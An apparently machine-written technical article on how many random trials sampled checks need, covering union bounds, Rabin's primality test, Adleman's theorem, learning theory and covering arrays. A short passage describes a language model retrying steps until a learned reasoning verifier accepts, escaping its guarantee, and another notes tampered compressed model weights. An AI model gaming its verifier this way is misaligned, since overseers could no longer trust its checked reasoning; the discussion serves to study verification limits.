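# Sample-size bounds for randomized verification: how many random trials a sampled check needs

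## What a sampled check is and what it certifies

A sampled check tests the claim that a property holds in every case of a large set. A verifier draws some of the cases at random, tests them, and accepts the claim if none fails. Computer scientists have used such checks since the 1970s to recognize prime numbers too large for the exact methods of the time, and the same reasoning now supports audits of machine-learning models, which usually have too many possible inputs to test them all. The verifier cannot be certain that the claim is true, since every draw may happen to land on a case that works. The theory of sampled checks is about how likely a false claim is to pass in this way, and how many draws make that rare.

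A text classifier is a program that assigns a label such as "spam" or "not spam" to a message. Suppose its developer has a message and a list of 10,000 rewordings of it, and claims that none of them changes the label. The claim is false because 500 of them do, but the verifier doesn't know this. She picks a rewording uniformly at random, runs the classifier on it and compares its label with the original message's. Her chance of finding a rewording that changes the label is 500 in 10,000, or 0.05. She repeats this until she has made 59 independent draws, each from the full list. The chance that all 59 miss is 0.95^59, or about 4.85%. With 58 draws it would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest number that brings the chance below 5%. She has checked less than 1% of the list, and she would need the same number of draws for a list of ten million rewordings if 500,000 of them changed the label.

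### The terms

A *claim* is a statement that a property holds in every case of a stated set, such as "no listed rewording changes the label". A *candidate* is the object the claim is about, here the classifier. The full example has 1,000 candidate classifiers, each with its own claim. A *perturbation* is one of the changes under which the claim must hold, here one rewording. A *counterexample* is a pair of a candidate and a perturbation for which the property fails, so the classifier above has 500.

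A *trial* is one independent random test. In the example, each trial evaluates a single rewording, but a trial can also evaluate a whole batch, so trials and evaluations must be counted separately. The *detection probability*, p, is a lower bound on the chance that one trial exposes the counterexample or set of counterexamples in question. Here p is 0.05 only because the example assumes 500 failures. A real verifier has to obtain p some other way, which is often the hard part. The *sampling budget*, K, is the number of trials.

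If all K trials come back clean, the verifier issues a *certificate*, which is her statement that the claim passed, with its error allowance and assumptions. A *false certificate* is one issued for a false claim. The *error allowance*, δ, is the largest probability of issuing any false certificate that she will accept. With p = 0.05 and 59 trials, she can write δ = 5%.

Current machine-learning research uses nearly the same definition. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what experiments can establish about the inner workings of neural networks. It defines a certificate as a rule that asserts a claim with error probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. Here the certificate is the rule rather than the statement it produces, but the guarantee has the same form, with α in place of δ. Because the bound holds whatever the true mechanism is, the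 probability comes entirely from the verifier's random draws and does not depend on any assumption about how often classifiers are robust.

### One-sided error

If one of the 59 rewordings changes the label, and the verifier confirms this by running it again, the claim is false and further testing cannot change that. If none of them changes the label, the claim may still be false. A true claim always passes because it has no counterexamples. The check can therefore accept a false claim but never reject a true one, which computer scientists call one-sided error. This property depends on the counterexample being real, so a check that sometimes reports failures where there are none does not have it.

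The best-known example is the test for prime numbers in Rabin's *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (1980). It picks a random number b below n, the number being tested, and does some arithmetic on powers of b. Certain results prove that n is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, and b is then called a "witness". Rabin proved that for every composite n above 4, at least three quarters of the possible values of b are witnesses. If n is composite, one round therefore fails to find a witness with probability at most 1/4, and k independent rounds all fail with probability at most 1/4^k, which for 30 rounds is below one in a billion billion. The test's only possible error is to report a composite number as prime.

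Rabin stresses that the bound holds for each n separately, not as an average over many numbers, so there is no composite on which the test performs badly. A theorem supplies p = 3/4 for every false claim of primality. The classifier example has no such guarantee, since a classifier could fail on exactly one rewording in 10,000.

### Three facts about probability

If K trials are independent and each misses with probability at most 1 − p, then all K miss with probability at most (1 − p)^K, because the probability that independent events all occur is the product of their probabilities.

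It is also true that 1 − p is at most e^(−p). The straight line 1 − p touches the curve e^(−p) at p = 0, and the curve bends upward, so the line never rises above it. Hence (1 − p)^K is at most e^(−pK), a form that is much easier to solve for K. The chance that every trial misses is at most δ as soon as

K ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

For p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives 59.9, which rounds up to 60 draws. That is only one more than the exact calculation gave, and the formula is simple enough to work out by hand.

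The remaining fact is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Adding the probabilities counts every outcome in those events at least once and may count some more than once, so the sum can be too large but never too small. University of Waterloo's *Foundational Inequalities*, a set of course notes, points out that the bound places no conditions on the events, so they need not be independent.

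Suppose the verifier tests two classifiers on the same 59 draws, and each has 500 counterexamples. Each passes with probability 4.85%, so by the union bound the probability that at least one passes is at most 9.7%. If the two classifiers fail on exactly the same rewordings, they pass or fail together and the probability is 4.85%. If they have no failing rewording in common, it is about 9.5%. The union bound holds however the failures overlap, so the verifier can use it without knowing the overlap, which is very useful when there are many candidates.

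### What a pass supports

Clean draws support the conclusion that no counterexample exists only if the verifier has reason to think that each trial would expose any false claim with a decent probability, as Rabin's theorem provides for composite numbers. Without such a reason, 59 clean draws do not show that there is no counterexample. If only one of the 10,000 rewordings changes the label, the claim is false, yet all 59 draws miss that rewording with probability 0.9999^59, about 99.4%.

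Without such a theorem, the draws still support the claim that counterexamples make up less than a share ε of the cases, under the distribution from which the verifier drew. This ε is the *tolerance*, the share of failing cases that the certificate does not rule out. Raskhodnikova's Boston University lecture course, *Sublinear Algorithms*, has a toy problem with the same structure as the classifier example. The task is to decide whether a long string of zeros and ones is all zeros. The algorithm reads 2/ε random positions and rejects if it finds a 1. An all-zero string always passes. A string in which at least a share ε of the positions are ones passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is at most e^(−2) and so less than a third. For strings that contain some ones but less than that share, she does not require a correct answer, and labels the region "don't care". In the classifier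 example with ε = 5%, this region covers every classifier that fails on between 1 and 499 rewordings.

To find the smallest tolerance that a clean run supports, the verifier sets (1 − ε)^K equal to δ and solves for ε. In an example from *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), an auditor tests a filter that should let every relevant item through, drawing one random variant of each of 300 relevant items. If all 300 pass, then at an error allowance of 2.5% the filter wrongly blocks at most 1.22% of variants. According to the paper, such a certificate applies only to the declared perturbations. Likewise, a certificate for the classifier covers the 10,000 listed rewordings and gives no information about any others.

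A third reading is that the claim is probably true. This is the most common mistake, and it comes from confusing the probability that a false claim passes with the probability that a claim that passed is false. Even if the first is at most 5%, the second can be far higher, because it also depends on how many claims were false to begin with. Suppose verifiers check 1,000 claims, every true claim passes, and every false claim passes with probability exactly 5%.

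| Claims false beforehand | False claims that pass (expected) | True claims that pass | Share of passed claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 900 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 25 | 500 | 4.8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 10 | 83% |

The check and δ are the same in every row. In the last row, most certificates are false because true claims are so rare that the small fraction of false claims that pass outnumbers them. In general, if a share f of the claims checked is false and a false claim passes with probability m, a passed claim is false with probability fm / (fm + 1 − f).

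Rabin called it "nonsensical" to say that a number which passed 50 rounds is prime with probability at least 1 − 1/2^100, since a given number is either prime or not. He instead said that in 2^100 applications of the test, the expected number of wrong answers is about one. That is correct, but it gives the error rate across all applications, including those in which the test exposed a composite, rather than the error rate among the numbers that passed.

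Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988), in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, worked out what happens to that second rate when cryptographers generate large primes by drawing random odd numbers until one passes the test. Fewer than one in a hundred odd numbers of 100 digits is prime, so the procedure typically tests more than a hundred numbers before it returns one, and nearly all of them are composites that could pass by mistake. If each composite passed a single round with the full probability of 1/4, about 97% of the 100-digit numbers that passed one round would be composite. As Beauchemin and colleagues observe, when primes are much rarer than the rate at which composites pass, a number that passes is almost certainly composite. They showed that a popular argument overlooks this. The argument would seem to justify a remark in Donald Knuth's standard textbook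 about the expected number of mistakes among a billion certified primes. Knuth's figure is still right, at least for large enough numbers.

His figure holds because most composite numbers have far fewer misleading values of b than the worst case allows. *The probability that a random probable prime is composite* puts that probability below 2.77 × 10^(−8) for numbers up to 10^100, and *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) describes it as vanishingly small for a random 500-bit number after a single round of Rabin's test. So the probability that a passed claim is false can be far below δ as well as far above it. These probabilities assume that the number was drawn at random from a known range. Hurd (2003), who formally verified the test, notes that the probability of primality after a pass depends on the set from which the number came. If the number comes from an unknown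 source, that probability cannot be calculated, and the same limit applies to a claim about a classifier from a developer whose record is unknown.

Beauchemin and colleagues propose that a verifier who knows nothing about the source may say that she believes the claim, and that if she is wrong, she has witnessed an event whose probability was at most δ. This is weaker than saying the claim is "probably true", and it is about as much as a pass can establish by itself.

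If the verifier does have a defensible prior estimate of how many claims are false, surprisingly few extra trials will close the gap. *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, to bound the probability that a number that passed t rounds of Rabin's test is composite by (ln n − 1)/4^t. For a 100-digit number, the factor ln n − 1 is at most about 229, and four extra rounds cancel it. In the classifier example, suppose that 99% of claims are false and each false one has 500 counterexamples. The verifier then needs 147 draws per classifier instead of 59 if she wants to reduce the share of false claims among the certificates from 83% to 5%.

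## The union-bound argument, step by step

A verifier needs 59 draws to test one classifier if she accepts a 5% chance of a false certificate and knows that a false claim means at least 500 of 10,000 rewordings fail. Now she has 1,000 classifiers. If the claims for all of them are false and she keeps to 59 draws each, each still passes with probability 4.85%, so on average she certifies about 48 false claims. The error allowance δ has to cover all her certificates together, so she needs more draws per classifier. How many more depends on whether she wants to catch a single false claim, all the false candidates on a list, or all the violating pairs of a candidate and a perturbation. People often confuse the bounds for these three cases.

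All of them rest on the same premises:

1. The candidates and the perturbations are on a list before the first draw, and nobody changes the list afterwards.
2. Each trial exposes the counterexample (or set of counterexamples) in question with probability at least p.
3. The trials are independent of one another.
4. The check is reliable, so that a verifier who lands on a counterexample recognizes it as one.

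The premises do not limit how many candidates are false, and they do not require the candidates to fail independently of one another.

Har-Peled (2018), in *Class notes for Randomized Algorithms*, illustrates the value of random draws with a game. An adversary puts three coins on the corners of a triangle, where the player cannot see them. In each round the player names one to flip, and she wins when all three show the same side. After every round the adversary may rotate the triangle. Until she wins, exactly one coin differs from the other two, so a player who picks at random wins each round with probability 1/3 and is still playing after i rounds with probability (2/3)^i. A player who follows a fixed sequence never wins against an adversary who knows it, because the adversary can always rotate one of the matching coins into the position she will name next. A verifier who always tested the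 same 225 rewordings would be in a similar position, since a developer could make sure the classifier worked on those.

### Bound A: one fixed false claim

Take one false claim and hold it fixed. As before, K independent trials all miss it with probability at most

(1 − p)^K.

The verifier wants this to be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives K ln(1 − p) ≤ ln δ. Dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, turns the inequality around:

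K ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)).

The simpler condition K ≥ ln(1/δ)/p, familiar from the single classifier, requires only 2.6% more trials than this exact form at p = 0.05. For δ = 0.01, the exact form gives 90 trials and the simpler one gives 93.

### Bound B: any false candidate among M

Suppose F of the M candidates are false. The verifier does not know F, but it is at most M. By bound A, each false candidate passes all K trials with probability at most (1 − p)^K. She issues a false certificate exactly when at least one of them passes, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most

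F(1 − p)^K ≤ M(1 − p)^K.

True candidates add nothing to the sum, because a certificate for a true claim is never false. Solving for K as before gives

K ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln(1 − p)),

or, in the simpler form, K ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / p. For M = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.05, the numerator is ln(100,000), about 11.51, and the exact form gives 224.4. The verifier needs 225 trials. With 224 the bound would be 1.02%, just over her allowance.

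In each trial she can draw one rewording and run all 1,000 classifiers on it. If one classifier gets a rewording wrong, others may well get it wrong too, so whether one passes can depend heavily on whether another does. The proof still holds because the union bound does not require independent events.

The sum M(1 − p)^K is also the expected number of false certificates when all M candidates are false and each passes with probability exactly (1 − p)^K. With the 90 trials that suffice for one classifier, the expected number for a thousand classifiers is 9.9. This figure is useless as a bound on a probability, since no probability exceeds 1, but it shows how badly 90 trials could fall short.

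### Why bound B has no factor N

The verifier does not need to multiply by N as well, even though each of the 1,000 classifiers must pass under all 10,000 rewordings and she does not know which rewordings might make one fail.

A false classifier fails on particular rewordings, and the random draws don't change which ones. For the proof, we choose one failing rewording for each false classifier, say the first on the list that fails. The verifier doesn't need to know which one it is. The classifier fails the check if any trial exposes this rewording, so it can pass only if all K trials miss it. If each trial exposes it with probability at least p, the probability that all K trials miss it is at most (1 − p)^K. The union bound adds one such probability for each false classifier, so the sum has at most M terms.

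Additional counterexamples cannot make a classifier more likely to pass. A classifier with 500 counterexamples passes only if all 500 stay hidden, which cannot be more likely than the first one staying hidden. Adding up probabilities over rewordings would be appropriate for a different event, that at least one counterexample stays hidden.

### Bound C: every violating pair

Sometimes we need the second event, in which the trials expose every violating pair. Suppose a developer's spam filter fails the check, and he decides to keep it and block only the rewordings that the trials exposed. A spammer who learns which ones he blocks will look for another that changes the label. Bound B does not help the developer, because it only makes it likely that a false classifier fails at least one trial.

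There are at most MN such pairs. If each trial exposes any given one with probability at least p, that pair stays unexposed through K trials with probability at most (1 − p)^K. By the union bound, at least one pair stays unexposed with probability at most

MN(1 − p)^K.

This is at most δ as soon as

K ≥ (ln M + ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln(1 − p)),

and the simpler form is K ≥ (ln M + ln N + ln(1/δ)) / p. The bound holds against someone who picks the pair after seeing the tests, because it covers all the pairs at once. Except with probability δ, no unexposed violation is left for the spammer to find. Someone who builds a new candidate after the draws is another matter, since that candidate was never on the list.

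Here p has changed from the probability that a trial exposes the classifier to the probability that it exposes a particular violating pair. When 500 of 10,000 rewordings fail, a single random rewording exposes the classifier with probability 0.05, but it exposes any particular violating pair with probability only 1/10,000. To reach p = 0.05 for each pair, a trial must run a random batch of 500 of the 10,000 rewordings. With M = 1,000, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is ln(10^9), about 20.72, and the exact form gives 404.02, which rounds up to 405 trials. The trial count doesn't reflect the 500 evaluations in each trial, which bring the total to 202,500 per classifier. That is about twenty times the length of the list, so in this example the developer would do better to run the whole list.

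Batches make bounds B and C easy to compare because both now use the same trial, with the same p. After 225 batches, the chance that any false classifier remains undetected is below 1%, even if each has only one counterexample. But each violating pair still has a 9.7-in-a-million chance of remaining undetected. If every classifier has 500 counterexamples, about five of the 500,000 violating pairs remain undetected on average.

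| Bound | What goes wrong with probability at most δ | Trials at p = 0.05, exact | Trials at p = 0.05, simple form | Trials at p = 0.025, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One fixed false claim passes | 90 | 93 | 182 |
| B | Some false candidate among 1,000 passes | 225 | 231 | 455 |
| C | Some violating pair among up to 10 million stays unexposed | 405 | 415 | 819 |

Doubling the number of candidates adds about 14 trials (ln 2 / 0.0513), however many there were before. Making δ ten times smaller adds about 45. Halving p roughly doubles the total number of trials. A verifier who uses bound C when bound B is enough runs 180 unnecessary trials, while one who uses B when C is needed has no guarantee.

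### Adleman's theorem

Bound B also yields a well-known theorem in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The theorem, from Adleman's *Two Theorems on Random Polynomial Time* (1978), concerns randomized algorithms that answer yes-or-no questions with one-sided error, such as Rabin's test for whether a number is composite. These algorithms never answer yes when the right answer is no. When the right answer is yes, at least half of the possible random bit strings are witnesses, meaning that they lead the algorithm to answer yes.

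Different inputs have different witnesses, but by the theorem, one fixed list of at most n strings contains a witness for every n-bit input whose answer is yes. An algorithm given this list needs no random bits. It tries each string in turn and answers yes if any run does.

This follows from bound B, with inputs in place of candidates and random strings in place of trials. The probability that K strings drawn at random include no witness for a given yes-input is at most 1/2^K. There are fewer than 2^n yes-inputs (if every input were a yes-input, the problem would be trivial), so the probability that at least one of them has no witness in the list is less than 2^n/2^K. For K = n this is less than 1, so some list of n strings must contain a witness for every yes-input; otherwise a random list would always fail. With n + 7 strings, a random list works with probability above 99%.

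Motwani and Raghavan's standard textbook, *Randomized Algorithms* (1995), proves the theorem by counting instead. They make a table with a row for each yes-input and a column for each random string, and mark each entry where the string is a witness for the input. At least half the entries in every row are marked, so some column has marks in at least half of the rows. They add that column's string to the list, then delete the column and every row in which it has a mark. The deleted column had no marks in the remaining rows, so at least half the entries in each of those rows are still marked, and they can repeat the step. Each step removes at least half of the remaining rows. Since there were fewer than 2^n rows at the start, none is left after n steps.

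The theorem proves that the list exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find it. The strings for inputs of one length may be unrelated to those for the next, and Motwani and Raghavan wrote that no uniform or practical way of removing the randomness was known. Anyone can draw a list that is almost certainly good, but checking it directly would mean going through all 2^n inputs. Complexity Subwiki's *Adleman's theorem* states the result for algorithms that can err in both directions, a version that Motwani and Raghavan credit to John Gill. For these algorithms, one first repeats the algorithm until its error probability on each input is below 1/2^n. The union bound then guarantees that at least one string of random bits gives the right answer on every input of length n.

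The same reasoning shows that some fixed list of at most 135 rewordings catches every false classifier among the 1,000, provided that each false one fails on at least 500 rewordings. This is because the sum in bound B drops just below 1 with 135 random draws. But the verifier has no easy way to find that list, and the list might not work for a classifier that someone trains next year.

### The same bound in learning theory

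Machine-learning theory uses bound B to work out how many examples a learner needs. The learner has M possible rules, called a finite hypothesis class, and m labeled examples drawn independently from some distribution. The learner picks any rule that gets every example right. The question is how often that rule will be wrong on new examples from the same distribution.

Call a rule bad if it is wrong on at least a share ε of them. A bad rule gets all m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most M bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives the sample is at most M(1 − ε)^m, which is at most Me^(−εm). With

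m ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, the probability that a bad rule survives is at most δ, and otherwise any rule she picks from the survivors has an error below ε. The standard reference is Haussler (1988), in *Quantifying Inductive Bias*. By "bias" he meant a learner's restriction to certain kinds of rules, and an earlier abstract of his, *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (1986), had already argued that one can measure this restriction in a way that bears directly on how well the learner does. In the formula the measure is ln M. A learner who considers fewer rules needs fewer examples.

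This is bound B with ε in place of p. Each rule is paired with the claim that its error is below ε, and any example the rule gets wrong counts against that claim. The sample sizes also carry over, so a learner with 1,000 rules, ε = 5% and δ = 1% needs 225 examples. She can choose her rule after seeing the examples without breaking the premise that the candidates come first, because all 1,000 rules were listed beforehand and the bound covers every one of them.

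Haussler had also worked on this with Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Manfred Warmuth. In *Occam's razor* (1987), they showed that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations gives an efficient learning algorithm, in the sense Leslie Valiant had defined in 1984. Shortness helps because it limits the number of possible rules. At most 2^100 rules take 100 bits to write down, and the natural logarithm of that number is only 69. At ε = 5% and δ = 1%, about 1,480 examples are enough to rule out all the bad rules.

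When a class contains infinitely many rules, ln M is infinite and the bound gives no finite sample size. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* showed that learnability in general depends on whether the class has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how many different ways the rules can label a sample.

Finite classes are still common in practice. The main reason, according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), is that developers train many models with different settings and pick the one that does best on a separate validation set. For the bound, this counts as learning from a finite class, where M is the number of models compared, regardless of how large each model is.

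### Learned verifiers of reasoning

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies the bound to programs that check the reasoning of language models. Such a verifier reads a problem and the reasoning so far, and outputs yes if the latest step is legitimate. Run on each step in turn, it either accepts the whole argument or reports the first faulty step. The learner chooses from a class H of verifiers, one of which is perfect, using a random sample of problems with worked reasoning in which the first fault, if any, is marked. A verifier errs on an argument if it disagrees with the perfect one at any step up to and including the first fault.

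Their proof for a finite class is the one above, with verifiers in place of rules. The number of sample arguments needed is again (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, where |H| is the number of verifiers in the class. With a million possible verifiers, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, this comes to 369 arguments. This number doesn't depend on the length of the arguments or the number of possible reasoning steps.

Balcan and colleagues regard this as the weakest of their guarantees, because it covers only arguments from the same distribution as the sample. If a language model is told that its third step was wrong, it will naturally try another and continue until the verifier accepts. By then it has queried the verifier many times, possibly with arguments quite unlike those in the sample, and the guarantee no longer applies.

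They therefore also look for verifiers that, on most problems, accept no faulty argument. If each problem has a small number of correct solutions for the verifier to accept, and the learner is given all of them, the number of samples needed still grows with ln|H|. But if there may be many correct solutions and the learner is given only one at random for each problem, the number grows roughly in proportion to |H| itself, and they prove a matching lower bound. The learned verifier in this case accepts an argument only if every member of H that fits the sample accepts it. It is therefore a combination of verifiers, and a class of |H| verifiers has 2^|H| subsets to combine. A union bound over all of them replaces ln|H| with ln(2^|H|), or about 0.69|H|. With 1,000 verifiers, the term goes from 6.9 to 693. The list in a union bound has to include everything that the procedure might end up accepting,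 so the logarithm stays small only if that list is short enough.

### How loose is the union bound?

For two false classifiers, the union bound was up to twice the true probability, depending on how much their failures overlapped. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) shows that for two rare events in a simulation, no tighter bound follows from their separate probabilities alone. A standard correction for overlap would not work either, because in one of his simulations with two obstacles, hitting one made hitting the other less likely in some layouts and more likely in another.

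The bound is loosest when the overlap is complete. If all 1,000 classifiers are false and fail on the same 500 rewordings, they pass or fail together. After 225 single draws, the true probability of a false certificate is 0.95^225, or about one in 100,000. Bound B is 1,000 times higher, but this adds only 135 trials to the 90 she needed. A bound that is too high by a factor c adds about ln(c)/p trials.

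The verifier can often lower Bound C by running all 1,000 classifiers on the same batches. Each batch then tests its rewordings on every classifier, so the pairs that share a rewording count as a single event: they all stay unexposed only if that rewording never comes up. The union bound then covers N events instead of MN, which removes the factor M and reduces the number of trials from 405 to 270. The larger number applies when each classifier gets its own batches.

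The union bound is close to exact when the classifiers' failing rewordings overlap little. Suppose all 1,000 classifiers are false and any two of them share 25 failing rewordings, about as many as two random sets of 500 would. The probability that two given classifiers both pass 225 single draws is then 0.9025^225, or about one in ten billion. Summed over all 499,500 pairs, this is less than 0.005%, while the union bound is 0.97%. The bound therefore exceeds the true probability that at least one classifier passes by at most half a percent of the bound's value.

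Aguilar Martín tested how tight the bound is in a case small enough to calculate exactly. He was checking learned models of a simulated cart against the cart's true motion on 40 random runs. Such a check can support a conclusion about a whole region of the cart's possible states and actions only if the runs reach every part of it. He divided the region that a run can reach in one step into eight equally likely cells and took one sample from each run, so the 40 samples were independent. As in bound C, a single empty cell counts as failure. A given cell stays empty with probability (7/8)^40, and summing over the eight cells gives a union bound of 0.0383 on the probability of failure.

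Two given cells both stay empty with probability (6/8)^40, about one in 100,000, and there are only 28 pairs of cells, so the overlap is tiny. The exact probability, which he found by subtracting the overlaps of pairs, adding back those of triples and so on, is 0.0380. The union bound of 0.0383 is 0.73% too high. He also repeated the 40-run test 400 times, and at least one cell stayed empty in 16 of them, a rate of 4.0% with a 95% interval from 2.5% to 6.4%. That interval is much too wide to separate 0.0383 from 0.0380, so the evidence that the bound is tight comes from the exact calculation. The repetitions mainly confirm that the simulation behaves as the calculation assumes.

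He wanted as many cells as possible, because smaller cells support a stronger conclusion, but he allowed only a 5% chance of failure. With nine cells, the union bound gives 8.1% and the exact calculation gives 7.9%, so he could have used at most eight cells with either method.

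## When set sizes cost only a logarithm

Doubling the number of classifiers adds only about 14 trials to bound B as long as p stays at 0.05. If p shrinks as the sets grow, the number of trials rises in proportion to 1/p, and the logarithmic dependence on set size hardly matters.

Suppose only one of the 10,000 rewordings changes the label, and the verifier draws uniformly. Each draw then finds that rewording with probability p = 1/10,000, so she needs 46,050 draws to catch one false claim with probability 99%. Running the whole list takes only 10,000 evaluations and is certain to catch it. The table gives the number of draws she needs for lists of different lengths.

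| Length of list (full check) | Draws if 5% of the list fails | Draws if one rewording fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 46,050 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 460,515 |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 4,605,168 |

Many of the 46,050 draws repeat rewordings she has already tested. If she never draws the same one twice, she needs no more draws than the full check, but she still needs 9,900 for a 99% chance of finding the single failure.

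Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, encounter this limit with language models. People who run a model on their own computer usually download a compressed copy, often made by someone other than the developer, and may want to know whether that person tampered with it. A verifier could recompute randomly chosen blocks from the original model and compare them with those in the copy. If someone has altered m of the N blocks, checking k blocks finds an altered one with probability at most km/N, so the number of checks needed grows as N/m.

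One of the models Liu and Tsai tested has 1.1 billion weights, grouped into about 4.3 million blocks of 256. If ten blocks were altered, a verifier would have to recompute 37% of all the blocks for a 99% chance of finding at least one altered block. Small changes can matter. Liu and Tsai got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by editing only the numbers that represent a single word. They recommend recomputing the whole file where that is possible.

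### Trials and evaluations

Larger batches raise p, but they don't solve this problem because the total number of evaluations stays the same. A batch of b rewordings includes any given one with probability b/10,000, so the verifier needs about 20.7 × 10,000/b batches. Each batch takes b evaluations, which makes the total about 207,000 for any b. With the batches of 500 in bound C, the total was likewise twenty times the full check.

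| Rewordings per batch | p for one violating pair | Trials | Evaluations per classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 207,223 | 207,223 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 405 | 202,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 30 | 150,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

The number of evaluations falls substantially only when a batch contains a large part of the list, and the last row is the full check.

Adding candidates also increases the work by more than the number of draws suggests. Bound B requires 225 draws for 1,000 classifiers, but the verifier has to run every classifier on every draw, for 225,000 evaluations in total. With 2,000 classifiers she needs only 238 draws, but the number of evaluations slightly more than doubles, to 476,000. This is still far fewer than the 20 million in a full check.

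The logarithm helps most when draws are hard to obtain, for example when somebody has to collect each record. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) considers a verifier checking an analysis that rests on k statistical questions about a population. She can reuse one sample for all k questions, so at a fixed accuracy her sample grows only with log(k/δ). At δ = 1%, going from a thousand questions to a million increases this factor by 60%. The certificate has to list the answers, and the paper's bound on its length grows in proportion to k.

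### Collecting every case

To expose every violating pair by drawing single rewordings, the verifier must draw each of the 10,000 rewordings at least once, since any of them might be a violation. This is the coupon collector's problem. Motwani and Raghavan prove that the chance of drawing all n items in n(ln n + c) random draws approaches e^(−e^(−c)) as n grows. For n = 10,000, the chance is about 0.06% after 72,000 draws, 37% after 92,000 and 99% after 138,000.

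The union bound also gives about 138,000 draws for 99%, so a sharper proof would barely reduce the number. The number is large because of the factor n in front of the logarithm.

Coupons can have unequal probabilities. *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (2012) treats the faults in a program as such coupons. It suggests that faults with exponentially decreasing probabilities might partly explain how the number of faults that the random-testing tool AutoTest finds grows with the number of tests.

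*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) uses coupon collecting to decide how often to repeat a test of a program that behaves randomly. The two coupons are a run that satisfies the tested property and a run that violates it. Violations are the rare coupon, so they determine the number of runs, and the result matches bound A. With an error allowance of 2%, the test needs 390 runs if a violation has probability 0.01, and 4,004 if it has probability 1/1,024.

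They chose p = 1/1,024 for a program that takes 20 random steps left or right, with a test that fails if it ends ten or more places to the right. The actual probability of failure is about 2.1%, for which 188 runs would be enough. Setting p too low doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can waste many runs.

### When one test covers many cases

A logarithmic bound saves evaluations when each one tests many cases at once. For example, a program with 100 on/off options has 2^100 possible settings, far too many to test. But suppose we only worry about faults that appear whenever two particular options have particular values. There are 4,950 pairs of options, each with four combinations of values, so we have 19,800 combinations to cover.

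If a tester flips a coin for every option, the resulting setting contains any given combination with probability 1/4. With 19,800 combinations in place of violating pairs and δ = 1%, bound C gives 51 random settings. Each setting takes one run of the program, which covers 4,950 combinations, one for every pair of options. Adding options doesn't change the 1/4. With 1,000 options there are about two million combinations, and 67 random settings cover them all with probability 99%.

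In software testing, a covering array is a table of settings that covers every such combination. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) uses random rows to prove that small covering arrays exist, much as in the proof of Adleman's theorem. For 100 on/off options, the expected number of missing combinations falls below 1 at 35 rows, so some 35-row table has none missing.

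For pairs of on/off options, an exact formula gives the minimum number of rows a table needs, which is 10 for 100 options. A tester who draws 51 random settings therefore does about five times as many runs as necessary, but doesn't have to construct the table. Sarkar and Colbourn report that nobody had found an exact formula for options with more than two values or for combinations of more than two options.

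In larger cases, combining the two approaches gives a smaller table. For example, a system of 54 components with three versions each has 18.8 billion combinations of versions across six components, all of which must appear. The argument with random rows alone guarantees a table of 17,236 rows, but the last few thousand rows cover very few new combinations. Stopping at 12,402 rows leaves at most 760 combinations missing, and adding one row for each gives a table of at most 13,162 rows.

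These bounds stay small only if each fault depends on a few options. If a fault needs t on/off options to have particular values, p is 1/2^t. For 100 options and δ = 1%, pairs need 51 random settings, triples need 140, and groups of six need 1,884. If a fault appears only when all 100 options are set in one particular way, p is 1/2^100, and random settings have almost no chance of finding it.

It also depends on the program failing every time the bad combination is present. If it fails only sometimes, a tester will want each combination to appear several times, which takes fewer extra rows than one might expect. For groups of six options with seven values each, *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) shows that every combination can be made to appear ten times with far fewer than twice the rows needed for one appearance.

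*Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?* (Majumdar and Niksic, 2018) applies the same argument to systems that run on many machines. Jepsen, a tool that tests such systems by randomly cutting the network between machines, had found a surprising number of subtle bugs. One was in etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. A network cut split five machines into a group of two, including the current leader, and a group of three. The three elected a new leader and changed a stored value from 0 to 1. A user who then read the value from one of the other two machines still got 0.

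A distributed system can run in a vast number of ways, but many of its bugs depend only on which few machines can't reach each other. If a coin flip assigns each machine to one side of a network split, any two given machines end up apart with probability 1/2, no matter how many others there are. For 1,000 machines, 26 random splits separate all 499,500 pairs with probability 99%. Majumdar and Niksic find that groups of up to three machines are enough to explain all the Jepsen bugs that fit their scheme.

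I think this explains quite well why random testing found those bugs, but it is weaker evidence about bugs in general. A random tester had already caught the bugs in the collection, so bugs that random splits rarely trigger would be missing from it. The theorem also guarantees only that the tests create the right conditions, so the programmer still has to write a check that recognizes the wrong behavior.

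### Covering an infinite set

If a perturbation can change each of d numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses in an image, by any amount up to some limit, there are infinitely many perturbations. Then ln N is infinite and bound C can't be used directly. One solution is a finite cover, a list of points chosen so that every perturbation is within some small distance η of a point on the list.

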